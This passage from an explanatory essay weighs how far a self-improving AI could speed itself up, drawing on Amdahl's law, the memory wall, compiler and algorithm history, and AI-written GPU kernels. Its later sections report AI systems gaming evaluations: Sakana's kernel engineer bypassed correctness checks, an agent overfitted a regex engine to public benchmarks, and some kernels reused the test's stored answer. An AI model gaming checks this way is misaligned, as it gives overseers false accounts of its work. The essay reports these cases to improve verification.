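The best-known reply to Amdahl came from John Gustafson at Sandia National Laboratories. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports results from three scientific programs on a machine with 1,024 processors, which simulated a beam under stress, waves on a surface and unstable fluid flow. Between 0.4 and 0.8% of the work was serial, meaning the processors couldn't share it. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for those shares, but Gustafson and his colleagues got 1,016 to 1,021.

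Gustafson explained that people seldom use a more powerful machine to run the same problem. They choose a finer grid or more time steps and let the program run for as long as before. Loading the program takes no longer than it did, but the work that the processors can share grows with the size of the problem. So he kept the running time constant instead of the problem. Let a run on N processors take 1 unit of time, with a share s′ going to serial work and p′ to parallel work. A single processor would need s′ + p′N to do the same job. This gives Gustafson's law:

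scaled speedup = s′ + p′N = N + (1 − N)s′

The two laws are consistent but define the serial share differently. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson defines it by the time on the parallel machine. Suppose that share is 0.4%. On one processor, the enlarged job would take about 1,020 times as long, so the serial work would be only about 0.0004% of it. Amdahl's formula uses this smaller share and also gives a speedup of about 1,020. In a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel accepted that larger problems make the serial work negligible and large numbers of processors very efficient.

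The invented mind could use the same approach. With memory search 100 times faster, it could finish its old problem in 40.6 seconds. Or it could still spend 100 seconds, with 40 on the other three parts and 60 on a search that covers 100 times as much. The old mind would have needed 6,040 seconds for this larger problem, so the scaled speedup is about 60, compared with the 2.5 that Amdahl's law gives for the original problem.

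The larger number matters only if the extra searching is useful. A chess program can nearly always use more search, but a mind that looks through 100 times as many memories and then compares the same few plans may hardly answer any better. If the extra memories lead to more plans, comparing and checking them also takes longer, which again limits how much faster the mind becomes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues similarly that when people work with AI agents, more agents get through more routine work in the same time, but a novel task still has to wait for human judgement.

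### Moving data

A processor can't do arithmetic on numbers that haven't arrived yet, so a local speedup on paper may not be one in practice. Wulf and McKee (1994), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, worked out how serious this could become. A processor keeps some data in a small, fast memory called a cache and fetches the rest from the slower main memory. If it finds a share h of what it needs in the cache, then the average time for a request is

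h × cache time + (1 − h) × main-memory time

Wulf and McKee assumed that the cache could supply 99% of requests and that main memory took four times as long. The average request then took barely more than one processor cycle, the basic step of the processor's clock. But processors were improving by 80% a year and main memory by 7%. At those rates, the average request would take 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. At least one instruction in five uses memory, so once the average request takes more than five cycles, memory limits the program's speed and a faster processor would not finish the job any sooner. They called this point the memory wall.

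They also thought their prediction was probably wrong, because every earlier prediction that computers would stop getting faster had been wrong. *The Memory Wall Fallacy* argues that the main mistake was to assume that a fixed share of requests miss the cache. Processors also didn't keep getting faster at the rate the prediction assumed. According to Hill and Marty's retrospective, a single processor core in 2017 was about 20 times slower than it would have been if performance had kept doubling every 18 months since 2003.

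The gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed did keep growing, though. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that peak arithmetic speed increased 60,000 times over 20 years, while the rate at which main memory supplies data increased 100 times. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports increases of 80 times for one kind of arithmetic and 17 times for memory in Nvidia's GPUs between 2012 and 2022.

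This especially affects language models. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an ordinary model has to read all of its weights from memory for each one. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists a model with 70 billion weights taking up 140 gigabytes. A 2026 Nvidia chip with eight stacks of memory can read about 16,400 gigabytes a second, by Ma and Patterson's figures. At that rate, reading the weights once takes about 8.5 thousandths of a second, so the chip can't write more than about 117 tokens a second for one user. Making the arithmetic 100 times faster would not raise that limit, even if the profile showed the model spending nearly all its time in matrix multiplication.

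The chip can work more efficiently by serving many users at once, because it can then use each weight several times after reading it. But it must also read a separate store of earlier context for each user, and when the context is long, that store can be as large as the weights. Moving data also uses energy. Patel and Singh put a single fetch from main memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with a few picojoules for a calculation on the chip.

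### Waiting for the outside world

A mind that acts in the world also has to wait for things it can't rewrite. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) timed three open-source agents on coding, command-line and research tasks. The tools took 13% to 48% of the total time, and the software that coordinates the model with its tools took up to 9%. If tools take 48% of the time, an infinitely fast model would make the agent only about twice as fast.

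The model's share of the running time depends heavily on the task. In the tests reported in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), it ranged from 71 to 98%. If the model became 100 times faster, those agents would become between 3.4 and 34 times faster overall. Even the upper figure is only about a third of a 100-fold gain, and it comes from the agents that spend the smallest share of their time on anything outside the model.

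*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers a mind that runs 365 times faster than the world around it. A web page that loads in one second would seem to such a mind to take more than six minutes. Suppose a project needs nine days of thought at normal speed and a one-day experiment. The thinking would shrink to about 35 minutes, but the experiment would still take a day, so the whole project would go only about ten times faster.

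The essay's answer is that the mind can switch to another task while it waits. During that one-day experiment, it could do the thinking for about 40 other projects. Its total output could rise 365-fold if it had enough projects and enough laboratories to run all the experiments. Each project would still take more than a day, and switching tasks doesn't help a project whose second experiment depends on the result of the first.

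### The cost of optimising

Finding and testing a rewrite takes time that the mind could have spent solving problems. Even measuring takes time, and the profiler Coz slowed programs down by 17% on average and by 65% in the worst case.

Suppose each of the invented mind's four rewrites takes 10,000 seconds to produce. The first saves 59.4 seconds on every problem, so the mind recovers that time after about 170 problems. The fourth raises the overall speedup from 16.8 to 100, but it saves just under 5 seconds per problem, so recovering the time takes about 2,000 problems. A mind whose work keeps changing might never meet that many similar problems. The earlier rewrites could make the fourth quicker to produce, but only to the extent that writing and testing code relies on the parts they sped up.

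## How large have such gains been in ordinary software and chips?

Measured speedups range from about 10% in ten years to a factor of more than 50,000 in a single lecture. Much of the difference comes from the baseline.

### Compilers

A compiler makes a program faster without changing its design, as an AI at the lowest of Yudkowsky's levels would. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting suggested, partly as a joke, that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, a claim now known as Proebsting's law. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take about 120 years.

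Scott (2001) explains in *On Proebsting's Law* how Proebsting arrived at 18 years. Proebsting supposed that programs run about four times faster with a compiler's optimisations switched on than with them off, and that researchers had been working on compilers for about 36 years. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so each doubling took 18 years. Proebsting chose the numbers to echo the 18-month doubling in Moore's law.

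Scott tested the ratio on a standard set of programs. Those that mostly handle whole numbers, including one that plays Go, ran 3.3 times faster on average with the optimisations on. Scientific programs that do a lot of decimal arithmetic ran 8.1 times faster on average, with individual results ranging from 3.5 to 17 times. Over 45 years of research, these averages amount to gains of just under 3% and just under 5% a year. The test somewhat understates what compilers do, because Scott's compiler still made small improvements to the code with its optimisations off.

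A more direct test is to compare an old compiler with a new one. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, compared versions of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, from 2010 and 2020. Proebsting's law predicts a speedup of about 1.5 times over those ten years. On a library that processes 3D models, the newer version mostly produced code that ran 10 to 20% faster, but a couple of routines became up to 5% slower and compiling took twice as long. The post suggests that compiler improvements double the speed of code every 50 years, instead of every 18 as the law states. But this was an evening's experiment on one library, which its programmer had already tuned carefully by hand, leaving less for the compiler to improve.

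### Multiplying matrices, from Python to hand-tuned code

The figure of over 60,000 comes from *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020), an article about where computer performance will come from as transistors stop shrinking. Its example program multiplies two matrices, or grids of numbers. According to davidmytton.blog's *Paper notes*, rewriting the four lines of Python in C made the program 47 times faster, and also tailoring it to the processor made it 62,806 times faster than the original.

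*Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018), an MIT lecture by the article's first author, goes through an earlier run of the same exercise in smaller steps. The matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, so multiplying them takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. The computer has 18 cores (separate processors on its two chips) and could in theory do 836 billion of these operations a second. The Python program takes nearly six hours, so it runs at less than 0.001% of that rate.

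| Version | Time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 |
| Compiler optimisations on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 |
| Working in blocks | 1.79 | 1.7 | 11,772 |
| Blocks within blocks | 1.30 | 1.4 | 16,197 |
| Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 |
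| Vector instructions, written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 |

Python is slow here because another program, the interpreter, reads, decodes and carries out each statement every time it runs, which is about 69 billion times for the innermost line. A C compiler translates the whole program into machine code before it runs. Java falls in between because it uses a just-in-time compiler.

Changing the order of three nested loops gives the next gain without affecting the answer. The computer fetches data from memory in short runs of neighbouring numbers. In the original order, the program uses one number from a run and then jumps 4,096 places ahead for the next, so it wastes most of what it fetched. In the best order, it works along the rows. The worst order takes 3,057 seconds in C, longer than the Java version takes.

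Working in blocks also saves fetches. Calculating one full row of the answer takes about 16.8 million memory accesses. Calculating a square block with the same number of entries takes about 530,000, because the program uses each number many times after fetching it. With blocks, the program had to go all the way to main memory about one-twentieth as often, but it ran only 1.7 times faster.

Splitting the blocks into smaller blocks at first made the program about 50 times slower. Leiserson had let it keep splitting until each block held a single number, so it spent most of its time on the splitting. Stopping at blocks of 8 by 8, 16 by 16 or 32 by 32 made it faster than the previous version, and 32 by 32 was the fastest by a small margin. The last two steps use vector instructions, which apply the same operation to several numbers at once.

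Most of the total speedup comes from the choice of starting point. The first four changes give a factor of 385, and a C programmer would get much of that by writing an ordinary program and switching on the compiler's optimisations. Using idle cores gives another factor of 18, but a mind that already kept all its cores busy would gain nothing from this. The remaining four steps, which need the most skill, together give a factor of about 7.7.

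Someone who started from a good existing library would gain even less. In the lecture, Intel's library of mathematical routines for its processors took 0.41 seconds to do the matrix multiplication, so the hand-tuned program beat it by 5%. That lead depends on how the library is timed, because Schardl (2023) found that it takes about 0.30 seconds when a program calls it repeatedly. The hand-tuned version reaches 42% of the computer's theoretical peak, so no further tuning of the same arithmetic on the same machine could make it more than 2.4 times faster.

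In other tests, too, the gain depends on the baseline. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) found that simple C was 237 times faster than plain Python, and that NumPy, a Python library that passes such work to compiled code, was 2,992 times faster. NumPy was therefore only about 13 times faster than simple C. Algorithmica's *Matrix Multiplication* starts from a simple compiled loop and makes it about 50 times faster, matching the speed of an expert library.

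Leiserson told his students that they generally wouldn't see improvements this large. Multiplying matrices is unusually well suited to tuning because it repeats one simple operation in a completely predictable pattern and nearly all of the work can run in parallel.

### Better algorithms

The very large gains that Sotala cited were in linear programming, between the late 1980s and the 2000s. Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits. For example, it can work out how much of each product a factory should make with the materials it has.

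Progress since then has been much slower. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared programs from the start and end of that period. Better algorithms had made linear programming about 9 times faster on average, and about 50 times faster when some quantities had to be whole numbers. Better hardware made both another 20 times faster. At the rate for ordinary linear programming, a hundredfold gain from algorithms alone would take about 42 years. These averages leave out some of the progress, though, because the old programs couldn't solve many of the harder problems in a reasonable time, and the new ones can solve some of them in seconds.

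Linear programming could be an unusually favourable case. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers 113 families of algorithms, each made up of the known methods for one problem. It uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace how the best method in each family had changed since the 1940s. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in quite new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved at least as fast as computer hardware.

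The gain from a better algorithm depends on the size of the problem, because a better algorithm usually changes how fast the work grows. With 100,000 orders, merge sort cut the shop's comparisons by a factor of about 1,600. With 100 orders, it would have cut them by a factor of four or five. So a mind can gain a lot from a better algorithm only if one of its parts handles a lot of data with a poor method and a better method is available. Sherry and Thompson's survey suggests that a better method often doesn't exist yet.

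Even when a faster algorithm exists, programmers don't always use it. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes speeding up at least two methods in scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, by more than 1,000 times. It also discusses a published Facebook algorithm for estimating how close someone is to each friend. The work required grew with the fourth power of the number of friends, and some thought reduced that to the square. For someone with 500 friends, that is up to 250,000 times less work. These are one programmer's anecdotes, so we can't tell from them how often such opportunities turn up. But they do show that experts haven't always tuned widely used code.

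### Chips built for one job

A self-modifying mind could also move some of its work to special-purpose hardware, like the shop's sorting circuit. *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (Hameed and colleagues, 2010) examines where the gain from such hardware comes from, using the example of encoding high-definition video. Much of this work is repetitive, such as comparing small blocks of pixels with similar blocks in nearby frames. A chip built only for this job used about 500 times less energy than a baseline system of four general-purpose processors. Energy use affects speed as well as cost, because heat limits how much a chip can do at once.

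A general-purpose processor uses very little of its energy for arithmetic. For each operation, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it, and move the numbers to the right place and back. Hameed and colleagues modified general-purpose processors step by step to find out how much of this overhead they could avoid. Features that help many kinds of program, such as vector instructions, made the system 10 times faster and reduced its energy use by a factor of 7. More than 90% of the remaining energy was still used for overhead.

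They then designed units for each stage of video encoding, which could carry out hundreds of operations per instruction. These units made the system about 25 times faster and 25 times more energy-efficient, bringing the total speedup to roughly 250 times. The system matched the speed of the special-purpose chip and used less than three times as much energy. But this last 25-fold gain applies only to video encoding. A mind would need similar units for every kind of work that takes up much of its time, and would have to manufacture new chips whenever it changed its methods substantially.

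This kind of gain is also hard to repeat. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) used the datasheets of thousands of chips to separate the gains due to better transistors from those due to better design. They studied chips for tasks such as decoding video and mining Bitcoin. Moving a task to its first special-purpose chip can bring a very large gain, but later improvements depended heavily on more and better transistors. They expect the returns from specialisation to shrink as transistors stop improving, because designers have only so many ways to arrange a fixed number of transistors for a fixed task.

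### AI and the cost of performance work

Most software has never had this kind of attention. Dan Luu, a programmer who has worked on processors and on the index of Microsoft's Bing search engine, argues in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* (2026) that the gap between how fast programs run and how fast they could run has been growing. Luu's explanation is that few programmers know how to close the gap and most companies have had no good reason to pay for the work.

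Luu estimates that AI often cuts the human time needed for a difficult optimisation by a factor of 1,000 or more, and thinks the cut in monetary cost is probably closer to 1,000. A programmer who might once have rejected a 2% speedup because it would take days to check can now ask an AI agent to try it. AI makes speedups easier to find, but they can still be small.

Some of the gains in Luu's own experiments were small. Luu asked an agent to speed up ripgrep, a fast file-search program, for the kinds of search that run on Luu's computer. After one round, ripgrep was 2% faster on searches the agent hadn't seen while working. In a separate experiment, the agent made ripgrep translate long-running searches into machine code in the background. A few very simple searches became two to four times faster, but the gain on a representative set was about 7%. Both experiments took only minutes of Luu's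 time. Reaching a factor of 100 would still take 233 successive gains of 2%, and there may not be that many left to find in ripgrep.

Luu also says that speeding up the search in this way is arguably silly. The obvious solution is to build an index, so that the program doesn't have to reread the same files for every search. Using an index would be a better algorithm, and about the only way to make a well-tuned search program dramatically faster.

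A mind editing itself could fit its changes too closely to its tests, as an agent did in another project. The agent spent a month building a regex engine, which finds text matching a pattern, and tuned it so closely to a public set of benchmarks that on other tests it was more than ten times slower than the best engines available. When Luu told the agent that it was doing badly on tests it couldn't see, it improved the engine until it roughly matched the second tier. Luu finds that current models are good at optimising against a clear measure but poor at designing the experiment, so a person still has to do that.

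Luu's program for playing the board game Azul is one of the few cases where someone has measured how extra speed affects ability. Luu believes it is the strongest in the world by a wide margin, mostly because of optimisation. Each doubling in speed seemed to add about 100 points on the Elo rating scale, which is used in chess. If that continued, a hundredfold speedup would add about 660 points, enough to win roughly 98% of games against the slower version. Searching further improves play in Azul, as it does in chess, but it may not help with many other kinds of thinking. Many of the optimisations also slightly changed the moves the program chose, and Luu had no easy way to tell whether a faster but slightly different player was better. A mind that optimised its own reasoning would have the same difficulty, and it would have no game score to use as a test.

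### When a factor of 100 is realistic

People have made software 100 times faster on many occasions, usually by replacing a very inefficient baseline, as with the Python program and the Facebook algorithm. A better algorithm can also speed up well-written code this much, as linear programming shows, but that took researchers years, and roughly half of the algorithm families in Sherry and Thompson's survey have improved little or not at all. Special-purpose hardware can achieve the same gain on a narrow and regular task, but usually only once.

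Code that experts have already tuned for the same job on the same machine shows few signs of such gains. Intel's matrix library left room for a speedup of at most 5%, ten years of compiler research made the 3D library 10 to 20% faster, and the first round of work on ripgrep yielded a 2% gain. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that future gains from software, algorithms and chip design will be large but "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

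A mind is likely to contain both kinds of code. Today's AI systems spend much of their time multiplying matrices, a highly regular operation that engineers have already tuned heavily. The tools and coordinating software around a model have probably been tuned less, so an AI could more easily find a hundredfold gain somewhere in them. But in the agents that Park and colleagues timed, even making the coordinating software 100 times faster would make the whole agent less than 10% faster.

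## What has AI achieved on the heavily used code that AI runs on?

A neural network spends most of its running time in a small number of short routines, called kernels, which the chip runs over and over. One kernel might multiply two matrices, and another might rescale a row of numbers to a standard size. Kernels are the nearest thing today's AI systems have to the most-used parts of a mind, and AI systems can now write and optimise them. To do this, a model writes ordinary program code, which engineers can test before any model runs on it, and doesn't change its own weights.

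### The optimisation loop

The job usually starts with slow but working code, often a few lines that use PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks. A language model writes a replacement kernel. Other software compiles it, runs it on test inputs and compares its output with the original's. If the outputs match within a set tolerance, the software times the new kernel. The system keeps the best kernels so far, shows them to the model along with their timings and any error messages, and asks for a better one.

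*KernelEvolve* (2026) describes a system that writes kernels for the models Meta uses to choose which advertisements people see. The kernels form a tree, in which each new one branches off from an earlier one. A kernel's score is its speedup over PyTorch, and one that fails to compile or gives wrong answers scores zero. The system can build on the highest-scoring kernel or try a less promising branch, in case the best kernel so far can't be improved much further. It also looks up notes on the chip it is writing for, because Meta designs some of its own chips and language models' training data contains no code for them.

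In *Kernel-Smith*, Du, Ge and colleagues (2026) instead keep a varied population of kernels, an approach they adapted from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. They worried about noise in the timings, because if timings vary by 10% and a good rewrite gains 2%, the search will often keep a kernel that only seemed faster by chance and then build on it. They brought the variation down to within 1%, partly by repeating each measurement and discarding outliers. They also trained a model on the individual revisions that had brought large gains, so that it would be better at making the next one. On KernelBench, a standard set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, it achieved the best average speedup of the models they compared. Two widely used programs for running language models have since accepted code from the system.

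Compiling and testing the code can take longer than the language model takes to write it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for one run of 40 attempts at Nvidia. The model took about 21% of the time, and compiling, running and profiling the kernels took the other 79%. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast model would have made that search only about 1.3 times faster.

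A common way to run code faster than PyTorch is to fuse operations. In its default "eager" mode, PyTorch runs one operation at a time, writing each result to main memory and reading it back for the next. A fused kernel does several operations while the numbers are still on the chip. PyTorch can also compile a sequence of operations and fuse some of them itself, so a kernel that is faster than eager mode may have a smaller advantage over compiled PyTorch, or none.

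### The gain depends on the baseline

Meta's system produced kernels that ran between 1.25 and 17 times faster than the PyTorch versions. The median of the eleven speedups in *KernelEvolve* is 4.6 times, for attention in a Llama language model, the step that works out how strongly each word should draw on the others. The 17-fold speedup was for a rescaling step on Meta's own chip, where PyTorch's version has probably been tuned much less than on Nvidia's chips.

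Many of the other results are for work that established libraries cover poorly, such as preparing data for the advertising models, which involves more than 200 operations. Sometimes just having a kernel is useful, because if the chip has none for one of these operations, Meta may have to do that step on separate servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay.

*KERNELSHIFT* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of how much the baseline matters. The researchers gave AI agents plain versions of kernels from four existing collections to speed up on an Arm processor. An agent could compile, test or inspect its code 40 times in all. The table gives the best agent's average speedup on each collection against both the collection's own optimised kernels and the plain versions after an ordinary compiler had optimised them.

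| Collection | Speedup over compiled plain code | Speedup over the collection's own kernels |
|---|---|---|
| ncnn, for running vision models | 12 | 2.74 |
| llama.cpp, for running language models | 16 | 1.95 |
| SIMD Loops, Arm's general examples | 3.3 | 1.56 |
| KleidiAI, Arm's hand-tuned AI kernels | 20 | 0.70 |

Across the six KleidiAI kernels, the best agent's code ran 20 times faster than the compiler's but slower than the code Arm's engineers wrote. It was faster than the engineers' code on two of the kernels and slower on the other four.

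Individual kernels show the same pattern. Agents typically beat llama.cpp's existing rescaling kernel by a factor of 6, mostly because that kernel had been tuned so little. It was only 1.3 times faster than plain code. The existing kernels for multiplying certain compressed matrices were 25 to 29 times faster than plain code, and the agents reached only 57 to 69% of their speed. But the agents' speedup over plain code was larger for the matrices, at least 14 times compared with about 8 times for the rescaling.

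More attempts helped up to a point. One model's kernels were 23 to 25% faster after 100 steps than after 40. Most of that gain came from restructuring a few kernels between about steps 40 and 60, and the kernels improved little after that.

The agents also had trouble with unfamiliar hardware. Arm's newer processors have instructions that work on whole tiles of a matrix, and using them well means organising the program differently. Huang and colleagues tested six kernels with both the old and new instructions. For three of the five models, switching to the new instructions more than halved the speed of their code relative to that of Arm's experts. Claude Opus 4.8 held up better, reaching 0.56 of the experts' speed. A mind that designed its own chips might have this problem with each new design, since there would be no existing code for it to learn from.

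Huang and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, to optimise 18 kernels for the exact matrix sizes in two language models. These kernels averaged 1.5 times the speed of llama.cpp's own. The language models then processed prompts 1.30 to 1.57 times faster but generated answers only 1.04 to 1.10 times faster, probably because fetching the weights from memory limits generation speed.

In *ForgeKernel*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also used recent models and slightly outperformed the experts on Nvidia's chips. Their system's kernels were 10% faster than the reference kernels on average over 29 tests. One agent plans the structure of a kernel and another writes the code. The agents can run, time and disassemble a compiled reference kernel, but they can't read its source.

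The gain was 1.6% in the 22 tests against expert libraries and 39.4% in the other seven, which were against kernels that other AI systems had written. Those seven tests account for most of the 10% average. On a public benchmark with a weaker baseline, ForgeKernel averaged a 5.54-fold speedup, so its measured gain depends heavily on what it is compared with. The 1.6% is about what one would expect, given that the hand-tuned matrix program in Leiserson's lecture beat Intel's library by 5%.

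### When each kernel becomes the next baseline

ForgeKernel can also use a kernel it has finished as the reference for a new run. The new run has to beat that kernel, so its gain is measured against an improved baseline. Chen and colleagues tried this with some first versions that came from a run with an expert kernel as its reference, and with others that a model wrote without a reference.

| Kernel | First version, compared with expert library | Second, compared with first | Third, compared with second | Total gain over expert library |
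|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With an expert reference* | | | | |
| Attention | +0.3% | +9.9% | +4.2% | about +15% |
| Sparse attention | −0.5% | +7.2% | | about +7% |
| Gated delta network, backward | +1.1% | +2.0% | | about +3% |
| *With no reference* | | | | |
| Attention | +22.8% | +5.0% | | about +29% |
| Gated delta network, forward | +82.6% | +9.5% | | about +100% |
| Fused sparse attention | +5.3% | +10.0% | | +15.5% |

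(Sparse attention looks at only part of the text. A gated delta network is a newer kind of network layer, and "forward" and "backward" are the two directions in which data passes through it during training.)

In the first row, the gain fell from 9.9% to 4.2%, but two gains are too few to establish a trend, and no other kernel has a third version. If every later gain shrank in the same proportion, the kernel would level off at about 18% faster than the expert library. The size of the gains depends partly on the targets. For runs against an expert kernel, the target was only to match it, which helps explain why the gains for the first versions in the top half of the table are so close to zero. For later runs, the target was typically 5% over the previous version, and a run could stop once it reached its target.

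At the best of these rates, about 10% a round, a factor of 100 would take 49 rounds. That would be about seven weeks at the pace of the fused sparse attention kernel, where each round took about a day. But the gains would have to stay that large, and the chip limits how fast any kernel can run. ForgeKernel stops when the latest gain is no larger than the noise in the timings, or when it runs out of budget.

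Some of the later gains came from redesigning the kernel. For sparse attention, tuning the existing structure gained about 4.5% and then stalled. The planning agent found that the chip did no useful calculation while it loaded the first data for a piece of work and stored the last results. The agent reorganised the kernel to store one result while loading the data for the next, which raised the gain to 7.2%. This fits Yudkowsky's view that an optimiser gets further if it can change a design, although the redesign added less than 3 percentage points.

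The system also carries forward notes about the hardware after testing each one on the chip. Without them, one kernel was about 15% slower, while another hardly changed. Chen and colleagues ran each comparison only once, so it's hard to say how much the notes help in general.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Speedups of 10 to 100 times have also been claimed for kernels. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, named after CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported that the company was claiming speedups of that size over ordinary PyTorch.

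The technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gave much smaller typical speedups, with a median of 1.34 times over all 250 KernelBench tasks and 1.52 times over the 186 where the system at least matched PyTorch. On complete neural networks, the median kernel was 8% slower than PyTorch's compiled version. Only a few operations reached 50 times or more, so the headline described extreme cases even before anyone found a fault.

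People outside the company soon tested the kernels. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* reports that one user found Sakana's system made things three times slower, and that Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle mistake in the code. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, describes how another user found that the system had exploited the way the evaluation program handled memory, which in a number of cases let it avoid the correctness check. The search selected for high scores, and skipping the work was a very effective way to get them.

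Sakana admitted this within days. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated". The real improvement would be closer to 10% to 100%, or a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

In September, the company published a fuller correction, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran a revised system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13. When they removed nearly 90 tasks with flaws that a system could exploit, the average fell to 1.49.

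They explain two of the most extreme results, neither of which relied on a memory trick. The first task was to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. The PyTorch version did a full matrix multiplication, including all the zeros. The new kernel just multiplied each row by one number and was 51 times faster. Its answers were correct, but a programmer could have got much the same speedup by changing one line of the PyTorch code.

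The second kernel was 124 times faster. Its task was a long calculation ending in softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list always had only one number in it, so its share was always 1, whatever the earlier steps produced. The kernel skipped those steps and wrote out 1. Again, the output was right because the task was badly designed, and the speedup would be useless in a real network.

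### Errors in measuring kernel speedups

The diagonal matrix is an extreme case of a weak baseline. Timing several alternatives and comparing the new kernel with the fastest avoids this problem. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) does this with PyTorch's eager mode, its compiled version and timings recorded earlier on the same hardware. The strongest baseline varies with the task. In Sakana's original results, compiled PyTorch was easier to beat than eager mode on simple operations but harder to beat on complete networks.

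Loose correctness checks let wrong kernels through. If every correct output lies between −0.01 and 0.01, and the check allows errors of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) found that the usual checks try only one input size and a few random samples, with tolerances typically 10 to 1,000 times looser than a kernel's measured error would justify. Its stricter test caught all nine kernels with deliberate mistakes, such as a missing square root, and passed all 15 correct ones. One version of Chen and colleagues' system produced an attention kernel that passed the output check and was 16% faster than the expert's, but it gained that speed by making its internal calculations less precise.

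A kernel's speed advantage can also depend on the size of the input. When Lange and colleagues tried their optimised kernels on new input sizes, some of the simpler ones lost much of their advantage, but a more complex kernel for image recognition kept it. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) adds hidden tests, which a model can't adapt its code to, and also measures memory use. Of the best model's kernels, 28% increased peak memory use, which a speedup figure doesn't measure.

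A kernel can also pass by reusing the test program's answer. The test program may calculate the correct output, then free the memory that holds it before checking the new kernel. If the kernel's output is assigned the same piece of memory, with the correct answer still in it, a kernel that does nothing will pass in almost no time. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* guards against this by rechecking every claimed speedup in a separate process, with a test for kernels that write almost nothing to their output.

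Timing errors can easily make a kernel look faster or slower than it is. A kernel looks too fast if its data is still in the chip's cache from the previous run, so careful tests clear the cache first. With very small kernels, the main processor can take longer to start the job than the job takes to run. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* also describes a home-made timing program that let the GPU idle between runs. The GPU lowered its clock speed, which made the kernel seem slow, and a real speedup was wrongly withdrawn for a while.

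Hari and colleagues use a check that can detect false speedups without identifying the trick behind them. They calculate the shortest time in which the chip could do the work, based on the arithmetic and data movement the task needs. For example, if a kernel has to move 3 gigabytes and the chip can move 3,000 gigabytes a second, the kernel will take at least 1 millisecond. If PyTorch takes 1.5 milliseconds, no kernel that does the whole task can be more than 1.5 times faster, so a reported speedup of 100 times must be wrong. Without this check and a language model's review of the code, their results would have been up to 1.9 times too high.

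An agent can use the same calculation to decide when to stop, because a kernel close to the limit can't get much faster. Hari and colleagues cut the text their models had to process by 19 to 43% by moving on from such kernels, and kept at least 95% of the speedup.

A self-modifying mind would need checks like these on its own work. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which analyses thousands of optimisation runs, describes the central danger as an agent that improves its score on an easily computed measure of success while its real performance stays the same or gets worse. In Sakana's case, outsiders could run the kernels and see the problem. But a mind that replaced its own parts based on a faulty test might damage the abilities it would need to notice the mistake.

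### Which large speedups survive

With stricter tests, typical gains over PyTorch are well below 10 times. Lange and colleagues got speedups of up to 2.5 times on the forward operations that run a network, and smaller ones on the backward operations used in training. Producing each kernel cost about $5 in model use and took under two hours on four GPUs, so even a modest gain can be worth having. On 59 KernelBench problems, Hari and colleagues got average speedups of 1.56 times with GPT-5-mini, a small model, and 2.07 times with GPT-5. When GPT-5-mini had to write the low-level code without their tools, its kernels ran at 0.40 times PyTorch's speed.

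Some larger speedups are also real, including the sixfold gain on llama.cpp's rescaling kernel. Meta's 17-fold speedup is the largest its engineers report from practical use, although it is over PyTorch on an unusual chip. The 51-fold gain on the diagonal matrix is real in the narrow sense that the new kernel gives the right answer 51 times faster, and a mind with a similar mistake in its code should fix it.

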